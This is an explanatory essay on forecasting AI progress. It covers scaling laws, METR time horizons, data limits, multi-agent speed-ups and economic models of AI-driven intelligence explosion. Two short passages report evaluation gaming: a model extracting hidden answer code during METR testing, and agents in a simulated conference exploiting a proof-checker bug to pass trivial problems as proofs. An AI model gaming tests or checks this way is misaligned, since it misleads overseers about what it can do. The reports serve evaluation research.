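Developers track a language model's training by its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss tends to fall as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. With an exponent of 0.05, close to early estimates for language models, that fraction is 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. If compute grew tenfold each year, the loss would fall by 11% after one year and 68% after ten.

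Sarma and colleagues count such scaling laws among the few inputs that are informative for forecasting. But the laws have broken down in some settings, and a lower loss doesn't show which new things a model will be able to do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model has to get every one right. As its reliability per step rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. Someone who only checks final answers would see an ability appear quite suddenly, although each step had improved smoothly.

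The best-known argument for scaling is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which holds that general methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. If intelligence is largely search, more compute should produce more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues reply that simply adding compute to brute-force search fails on almost all problems except toy ones.

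In chess, for example, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead one more move by either player takes about 35 times the computation. With ten billion times the compute, an exhaustive search could look only six or seven such moves further. Chess engines became superhuman by learning which moves to ignore and by judging positions without playing them out. These shortcuts make compute useful, but they can also limit what a system achieves, because running it longer won't help it find possibilities it never considers.

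The relation between compute and ability could lie anywhere between two extremes. If each step up in ability requires ten times the compute of the last, tenfold annual growth in compute raises ability by one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to compute, ability also grows tenfold a year. Both descriptions assume a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, as they do in degrees Celsius. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists for AI. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better.

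### Measuring AI in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the most influential answer to this problem. It measures how difficult a task is by how long people take to do it. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

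1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. They have about five years' experience on average, but no previous knowledge of the project.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools such as a code editor, and software grades most of the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

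The curve gives the probability of success as P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model takes. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

The time horizons METR measures have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about twelve hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra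 (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

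Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, which matches the estimate for effective compute. The two have not always grown in proportion, though. When time horizons doubled every 210 days, they grew only 3.3-fold a year, while effective compute was already growing quickly and steadily, according to Genewein and colleagues. Developers then changed how they used that compute. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. A forecast based only on the quantity of compute would have missed this change.

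### How far to trust the horizons

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, including tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

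The measurements become very imprecise at the top of the range. Opus 4.6's horizon of twelve hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates, because timing several experts for a week or more on each task is slow and expensive.

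Equal multiples of a time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early exponential growth in time horizons may have come from models crossing this range.

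Models also sometimes cheat. While evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, among other tricks. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

A larger problem is that METR's tasks are more self-contained than most work and have clearer criteria for success. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and in one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff found none of the designs good enough. Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models are improving at this kind of task too, but there are too few of them to estimate a growth rate.

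OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, perform in the company's own research. Its main result, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that the agents complete 46% of delegated tasks that would take people two to four hours. That would put the 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, at under three hours for real research, compared with about forty hours on METR's tasks.

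Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at 80% reliability and finds a larger gap. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the real horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the real horizon inside Google, which is about nine minutes. The gap also grew between June and October. One objection Naam lists is that some tasks are impossible, which matters a great deal at such a high threshold. If a fifth of the tasks employees hand over were impossible, a model that did all the others perfectly would only just reach 80%.

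Even so, the gap is too large for forecasters to ignore. METR's trend is good evidence about work that software can check, but much weaker evidence about research as a whole.

Nobody can extend the line to superintelligence either. At the current pace, nine more doublings would take the horizon from forty hours to ten working years in under three years. But Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence involves tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, which is not the same as one very long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. To meet the standard, AI would have to do the work of a whole research field, which the horizon doesn't measure.

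### Extending present methods and replacing them

Developers usually begin building a leading AI system with *pretraining*, in which a large neural network learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The network is usually a *transformer*, a design that relates each piece of text to the surrounding text. Developers then train it further on instructions and practice problems. When people use the finished model, it can reason at length before answering, look things up and run programs, but its internal settings stay fixed.

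Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this recipe is not enough for human-level AI. They describe two ways of going beyond it. An *evolution* adds parts to the recipe, and many researchers are already working on such additions, including models that go on learning after release, models with much longer memories, and agents that make better decisions in changing surroundings. A *paradigm shift* replaces something basic, such as the network's design or its training procedure. It might involve hardware that works more like neurons, or a system that learns from the start by acting rather than reading.

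The difference between evolutions and paradigm shifts matters to a forecaster because evolutions produce papers, prototypes and partial successes along the way, while Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. The boundary isn't sharp, though. Their discussion of evolutions includes systems with an internal model of how the world behaves, but their examples of a paradigm shift include an explicit model of the same kind. A forecaster who wants to give the two separate probabilities should decide in advance which changes would count as which, because anything that works will look like a natural extension afterwards.

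Some faults of current systems might be signs that extending current methods won't be enough. One arises when a model learns to act from records of what people did. Suppose a doctor sees a test result, diagnoses a bacterial infection and prescribes an antibiotic, but the record omits the test. A model trained on many such records learns that an antibiotic prescription is a sign of bacterial infection. If it then prescribes an antibiotic on a guess, it may take its own prescription as evidence that the patient has an infection. More text of the same kind doesn't fix this, because it also omits the reason for the doctor's decision. Letting the model act and see the results can help, and developers already do some of that.

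This and other known faults, such as inventing facts, have become less severe with each generation of models. That favours evolution, but it doesn't show that any of these faults will disappear.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. He considers text a poor substitute for experience because it leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching and touching things. LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system built around a *world model*, which learns from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. Its predictions ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. To plan, the system tries out actions inside the world model and picks the ones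 with the best predicted outcome.

In talks, LeCun also argued that errors accumulate as a language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has an independent chance e of introducing an error that later pieces can't correct, the chance that an answer of n pieces stays correct is (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of staying correct, and an answer of 10,000 pieces has almost no chance.

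The results of 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence against this argument. If a week-long programming task takes 10,000 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that succeeds half the time must make fewer than one mistake in 14,000 steps. Much more likely, models notice and repair many of their mistakes, for example when a program fails to run, so errors no longer simply accumulate. AI has also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check line by line.

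The argument about experience has held up better. The most impressive results are in mathematics and software, where text contains nearly everything relevant and a program can often check the answer. These results are weak evidence about whether a system trained mainly on text can run a laboratory or repair a roof. Genewein and colleagues also say that current models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments.

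There is also a theoretical reply, based on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as evidence arrives, and plans accordingly. No computer can run it in full, but much of what it does is prediction, and pretraining a very large network to predict varied data can serve as a rough, feasible approximation to that part. Developers would then need to add planning, which is roughly what they do when they turn a language model into an agent. Genewein and colleagues take this as some reason to think that present methods face no fundamental barrier, though they call the arguments incomplete.

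Part of the dispute is about what counts as a language model. The systems that solve hard problems today learn from practice as well as text, and they search, use tools and check their own work. So LeCun could be right that predicting text is insufficient, and systems that companies still call language models could still reach human level. The argument about experience matters most for strict definitions of superintelligence, which require a system to excel in nearly every area of human activity, including those that people learn mostly by doing.

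### Running out of text

Larger models need more data. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. In 2022, DeepMind's model Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained on too little text for their size, which showed that model size and training text should grow together. The largest training runs have used about four times as much compute each year. If developers split that increase evenly between model size and text, both double every year, and after five years developers need 32 times as much text. People write new text much more slowly than that, and by one estimate the supply of high-quality text will run out later this decade.

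One remedy is to train models on text that other models have written. If developers do this naively, each model copies the previous one's mistakes and loses some of the variety in the original data, so performance levels off or declines after several rounds.

Game-playing programs show how to avoid this. DeepMind's AlphaZero began with a network that suggested moves almost at random. A search looked ahead from those suggestions and usually found a better move, which the network was then trained to suggest straight away. The improved network made the next search stronger, and repeating this cycle made the program superhuman at chess and Go without any human games. A language model can do something similar by working on a problem for a long time and keeping only the solutions that pass a test. The next model learns to produce those solutions directly. The new data is better than the old because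 more computation went into producing it and the test removed the failures.

Simulations can also supply data, as can agents that act in the world and record what happens. Genewein and colleagues conclude that if compute can generate data about as fast as larger models need it, the data shortage will slow progress without stopping it.

That depends on having a reliable test. A computer can check a proof or run a program, and the rules of chess determine who has won. No comparable test exists for whether a research direction is promising or an essay on ethics is sound. The shortage of human text may therefore barely slow AI in mathematics and programming but remain a serious problem in other fields. METR's results fit this pattern, since models do best where software can grade the answer and do worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

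### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a deeper limit called the *abstraction barrier*, which is that AI trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't discover basic new ones. The writing already contains concepts such as force, cause and gene, which people extracted from raw experience over centuries. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't extract concepts this way, because something with experience has to connect symbols to physical reality.

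A model trained only on text from before Newton would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to draw on. Even if there were as much of this text as developers use today, Genewein and colleagues think it very improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. On this view, AI's rapid gains on benchmarks reflect mastery of what people already understand, and will slow down once models have learned it.

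The example supports the claim that new concepts require contact with the world, but it doesn't show that a machine with such contact would fail. A person who had read only pre-Newtonian books and could make no observations wouldn't arrive at general relativity either. Physicists developed the theory through more than two centuries of measurement and argument, so a fair comparison would give the model telescopes, laboratories and time.

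Lerchner's requirement of an *experiencing* agent is a stronger claim that depends on disputed views about the mind. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, because it learned which features of a chess position matter without being taught any. A defender could answer that its programmers supplied the board and the rules, whereas a scientist has to work out what the pieces are. New proofs of famous conjectures, though hard to find, also leave the question open, because people had already stated the conjectures in their own concepts. An AI system would provide better evidence if it formed a new concept from raw measurements and scientists then found they needed that concept.

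If the barrier is real, training through interaction might still overcome it. Otherwise, AI would have to test each new concept against reality, and its progress would depend on the speed of experiments, because faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions or the growth of organisms. Individual systems might then stay near human level in originality while far exceeding people in speed and memory. Large groups of them might still count as superintelligent, depending on the definition.

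### Groups of AI systems

If individual systems stop improving at about human level but effective compute keeps growing, developers could run millions of them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of such systems, each running much faster than a person, would still fall short of superintelligence.

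Like people in an organisation, these systems could specialise and work in parallel, but they would also have advantages that people lack. A company can train one copy for a job and then duplicate it with everything it has learned. Copies can exchange information much faster than people can talk. A human chief executive needs layers of managers because nobody can hold ten thousand conversations a day. An AI executive could hold that many by running in parallel, so large AI organisations might need much less bureaucracy.

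A group can also become an agent, with beliefs and aims that differ from its members'. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed this idea in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three AI managers have to decide whether to manufacture a chip, and company rules require them to do so if it is both fast and cheap. The first manager thinks it is both. The second thinks it is fast but not cheap, and the third thinks it is cheap but not fast. If they vote on each point separately, a majority will find the chip fast and a majority will find it cheap, so the company will manufacture a chip that two of its three managers would have rejected. The decision depends as much on the voting procedure as on any manager's opinion, so knowing each system's abilities and aims isn't enough to predict what the company will do.

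K. Eric Drexler described a looser arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected a growing collection of AI services rather than the single ultraintelligent machine Good had imagined. Each service would have a limited job, such as translating documents, designing parts or testing software, and some would develop new services. Together they could eventually do everything people associate with superintelligence, although no single system would have general abilities and long-term goals of its own. Nobody would have to plan the whole collection, because customers would buy the services they found useful and prices could direct work to whichever system did it best.

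This picture partly matches current practice, since people mostly give AI limited tasks and systems call on separate tools. But Drexler's services are specialised, and specialisation in today's groups of AI systems is often superficial. Genewein and colleagues observe that the members are commonly copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions. So far, the groups have gained mostly from working in parallel. This could change if specialised models prove cheaper to run.

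### How much faster is a thousand agents?

Some parts of a task can't begin until others have finished. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, shows how much this matters. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest equally, the speed-up over one worker is:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose 5% of a task is sequential. With a thousand agents, the speedup is S = 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. As more agents are added, the second term approaches zero and S approaches 1/0.05, so they can never do the task more than 20 times as fast as one agent.

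This version of the law leaves out the cost of coordination. Suppose that every agent also adds 0.01% of the original task's length, because the others have to read its reports and fit its work in with theirs:

| Number of agents | Speed-up with no coordination cost | Speed-up with coordination cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 |

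Under this assumption, a group works fastest with about a hundred members, and ten thousand agents are slower than a single agent. Real groups can reduce the coordination needed by dividing into teams, so that not everyone has to keep track of everyone else. A forecaster can therefore conclude little from a group's size without knowing how it is organised.

Research in 2026 on "multi-agent scaling laws" examines the same factors. According to Genewein and colleagues, the studies look at how adding agents saves time but uses more total computation, and at how the result depends on the group's structure and on how far the task can be split up. In the example above, even with no coordination overhead, a thousand agents do the job 19.6 times as fast as one agent but occupy about fifty times as much computing capacity per task, if the idle agents keep their hardware reserved. That is worthwhile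 for an urgent problem but wasteful for most others. No general law yet predicts how a group's abilities grow with its size.

Amdahl's limit is less severe than it looks, because it applies to one fixed task and because faster hardware speeds up the sequential part too. A large organisation can work on thousands of separate problems at the same time. If each of the thousand agents thinks ten times as fast as a person, the group finishes a task about 196 times as fast as one person would. But faster thinking does not shorten sequential steps that take place in the physical world, such as a six-month drug trial.

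### Copies that fail on the same tasks

Adding agents helps less if they all make the same mistakes, just as adding people to a crowd can't remove an error they share. Copies of one model share everything they learned in training, so shared mistakes are likely to be a bigger problem for them than for people.

METR's measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5 show how often copies of a model can fail on the same tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have failed all six attempts on only one task in 64, so six copies with a perfect way to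 recognise a correct answer would have solved 98% of the tasks, rather than the roughly two thirds they would actually have solved. A hundred copies might solve a few more, but there is little reason to expect them to do well on tasks that the first six all failed.

Voting does not correct errors that copies of a model share, because the copies with a misconception will outvote any that happens to avoid it. Giving copies different instructions can lead them to reason differently, but whether this produces the benefits of a truly mixed group is an open question. Using models from several developers should help more, though less so if those developers trained on much the same text.

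Mistakes can also spread after the work has begun. In a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon used the same trick on problems they hadn't solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. Counting accepted proofs would have made the group seem to be getting better at mathematics.

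## Modelling AI that improves AI

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves open whether each round of improvement would come sooner than the last. Economists similarly ask whether, in human research, enough new researchers arrive to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Most models of recursive self-improvement use the equation economists developed to study this question.

### The growth equation

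Let A stand for the algorithmic efficiency of AI software, and L for research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. Then:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · L^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and k is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage by which efficiency rises in a given time:

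growth rate = k · L^λ / A^β

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI can do all of it, L is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as A rises if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the *returns to research effort*.

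Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and point out a weak step. If better software only makes models cheaper to run, the number of AI researchers clearly rises in proportion to A. If it makes models more capable instead, the modeller has to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number also rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

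### Does each doubling come sooner?

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. When efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, which speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. But further improvements are harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. Overall, growth is 1.07 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long as the last.

If λ is only 0.35 and β is still 0.5, r is 0.7. The extra researchers now speed up progress by a factor of only 1.27, which doesn't make up for the 1.41, so each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last. The two cases drift apart slowly at first. If the first doubling takes six months:

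| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 15.3 months |
| First ten doublings together | 3.7 years | 5 years | 8.3 years |
| First twenty doublings together | 5.6 years | 10 years | 32 years |

The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up, but the difference λ − β determines how sharply, so two forecasters who agree about r can still expect quite different takeoffs. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, for example, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the last rather than 93%.

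### Estimates of r

The best-known recent estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 compared progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and the 90% interval extends below 1 for two of the three subfields.

Chan and colleagues average these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and then calculate how quickly AI progress would accelerate after full automation. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improvements alone raise training efficiency. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

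The value of λ is suspicious, though. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Chan and colleagues discuss a likely reason, which is that compute grew alongside the number of researchers over the period of the data, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from compute. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, also bring big gains only in large training runs. If compute stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical figures.

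Other errors make the estimate too low. Most studies leave out improvements that developers make after pretraining, such as better tool use. Counting researchers also ignores differences in their ability. A few brilliant researchers may be able to do what no number of mediocre ones could, and if so, more capable AI would contribute more than the proportional assumption allows. The evidence is compatible with r above or below 1, and nobody has a good estimate for the situation that matters, in which AI does the research and the stock of chips barely changes.

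### Why the equation's infinity is not a forecast

When r is above 1, each doubling takes the same fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. When r is 1.2, that time is 6/(1 − 0.933) months, or about seven and a half years. With Chan and colleagues' figures, efficiency becomes infinite after about 19 months, two months after progress reaches ten times its present speed.

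No real system could do this. A given calculation needs some minimum number of steps, chips run at a limited speed, and some problems can't be solved until others have been. As software approaches these limits, improvements get harder to find and r must fall below 1. Genewein and colleagues expect the growth curve to bend into an S shape well before anything becomes infinite, but don't know where. Economists have also tested the equation mainly on fields that grow by a few percent a year, so there is little reason to trust it when software doubles every few weeks.

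The early part of the curve is more useful to forecasters, who can ask whether the next few doublings will come faster than the last few, and how many remain before progress reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden model both questions in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They also model how large the first jump in speed would be, which is easy to overlook when focusing on the threshold at r = 1.

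That jump could be enormous. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day, and models have used about 500,000 tokens to attempt research tasks that take a person a working day. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second to get a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

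Suppose, more cautiously, that full automation multiplies research labour by a thousand. Even with λ at 0.35, progress becomes 11 times as fast. At r = 0.7 it then slows down, but efficiency would have to rise ten-million-fold before progress returned to its old pace. The first ten doublings would take about nine months instead of 8.3 years. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway growth, but progress could still be very fast for a year.

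All of these calculations assume that AI researchers need only the compute they run on. In practice they also have to test their ideas.

### Adding compute as a second input

An experiment on a new training method can occupy thousands of chips for days. To allow for this, replace L in the growth equation with research output F, which depends on both labour L and the compute K available for experiments. With equal weights on the two, a standard formula is:

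F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough clever thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, the scarce input holds back the plentiful one. Start with K = L = 1 and let labour grow without limit. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks to nothing and F approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

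| Research labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| No limit | 2 | 32 | No limit |

The ceiling on research output is a twofold rise at an elasticity of 0.5, 32-fold at 0.83 and more than 500-fold at 0.9, so a small error in the elasticity can make a tight bottleneck look loose. With λ = 0.6, a 32-fold rise would still make software progress eight times as fast, although growth could not keep accelerating while compute stayed fixed.

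Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this affects the condition on r. If σ is above 1, compute drops out and the condition is λ > β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With equal weights, Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 becomes 0.70, which is less than their β of 1.01, so the explosion fades. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

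### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies respond to such a change by switching heavily to the cheaper input, the two inputs are good substitutes.

The first version of the analysis compares researchers with raw compute. As compute got cheaper, the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ. On this evidence, abundant AI researchers could largely make up for scarce compute.

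The second version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the leading models, so it counts how many such experiments a company can afford. Leading models grew so fast that the price of each of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. We would expect this if neither researchers nor experiments can easily replace the other, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

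The disagreement is about whether research is limited by raw compute or by the number of large experiments. Raw compute is the right measure if small experiments reliably predict what will happen in a large model. If surprises keep appearing at full scale, the number of large experiments matters more. Better algorithms don't relieve a shortage of large experiments, because they make the experiments and the leading models more efficient by the same factor. AI researchers could relieve it by learning to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. Extrapolation already works for some things, such as predicting a large model's loss.

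Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because the analysis has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio to every company and year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. This weakens the second estimate most, because the assumption itself keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The first estimate changed when they controlled for the size of training runs, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

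### Loops through software and chips

AI can increase other things besides research labour. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback loops that run through software, chip design and chip production.

The software loop is the fastest because a company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it has one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to search for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. Savings like this are small, but they require no new equipment, and the next search can begin immediately.

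In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that do more computation for the same money, and the new chips run more AI. AlphaEvolve has also improved circuits in production chips. A factory has to manufacture each design before it can be used, which takes at least months. The chip-production loop is slower still because AI and robots have to build more factories, chipmaking machines and power plants. But it has the most room to grow, since it can increase both the number of chips and the computation each one does.

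These slower loops matter most if σ is below 1. AI research would then speed up until it ran short of compute, and further acceleration would depend on how quickly chips improved or more were made. Factory construction and electricity supply would therefore be useful indicators for forecasters. A software explosion, by contrast, could happen inside one company with few visible signs.

### What the published models calculate

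Several groups have built these loops into full models. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, stay closest to the simple equation. They assume that AI can do all AI research and use historical data to assess whether r exceeds 1. They conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden add uncertain values for the initial jump, r, the limits to software and the efficiency lost by working in parallel, and run the model many times. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

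*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, presents a newer model that connects research in several fields, so that advances in software help hardware research and vice versa. Chan and colleagues report that the model gives conditions under which research labour and economic output would grow to infinity in finite time. Fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can meet these conditions even if some tasks resist automation. The software and hardware feedback loops may therefore accelerate together when neither would alone.

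GATE, which the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, models the whole economy. In the model, investors pay for chips and for research into better hardware and software. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, which raises output, and investors spend some of the extra output on more compute. Because the main feedback runs through money and physical investment, GATE is better suited to questions about decades of growth than to questions about a sudden acceleration inside one company.

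In the AI Futures Model, built by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI first automates coding, then automates *research taste* (the skill of choosing which experiments to run), and finally improves itself to superintelligence. The model derives the date when coding is automated partly from METR's time horizons. It tracks experiment compute separately from labour, so adding coders helps less and less unless the choice of experiments also improves.

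| Model | Structure | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | One software loop after full automation | Historical returns to research | Whether progress accelerates |
| Davidson and Houlden | The same loop with an initial jump and a limit | Size of the jump, r, distance to the limit | Years of progress compressed into one |
| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek | Linked fields of research | Automation and returns in each field | Conditions for explosive growth |
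| GATE | AI development inside a whole economy | Investment, compute needed for automation | Paths of automation and output |
| AI Futures Model | Milestones from coding to superintelligence | Time horizons, compute, research taste | Probable dates and takeoff speed |

A forecaster can't average the models' outputs because the models were built to answer different questions. Davidson and Houlden also took several of their estimates from the same earlier work that Eth and Davidson used, so agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were independent.

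*AI 2027* (2025), the AI Futures Project's earlier and better-known scenario, came with a separate takeoff forecast. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and makes AI research go five times as fast as it would with people alone. Later milestones raise the multiplier to 25, then 250, then 2,000, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The forecasters dated each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it from the previous one, then dividing by the speed-up. If a step would take people 20 years and research is running 40 times as fast, it takes six months.

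The division is sound, but nobody has good evidence for the figures used in it. People have never made the step from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligence, so any estimate of how long it would take them is a guess, which makes the dates uncertain too. The early part of the forecast has held up better. In *AI 2027*, AI triples the speed of algorithmic progress in January 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the real speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario.

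### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, gave the most influential evidence of diminishing returns. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in farming and medicine. If every field needs more and more researchers just to keep up its pace, it seems strange to expect AI progress to accelerate.

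The same data show why the objection isn't decisive. In the growth equation, when growth is steady, extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and r equals the number of times output doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled. Between the early 1970s and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r was about 5. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but if chips had been doing the research, each advance would still have added more than enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty of the next.

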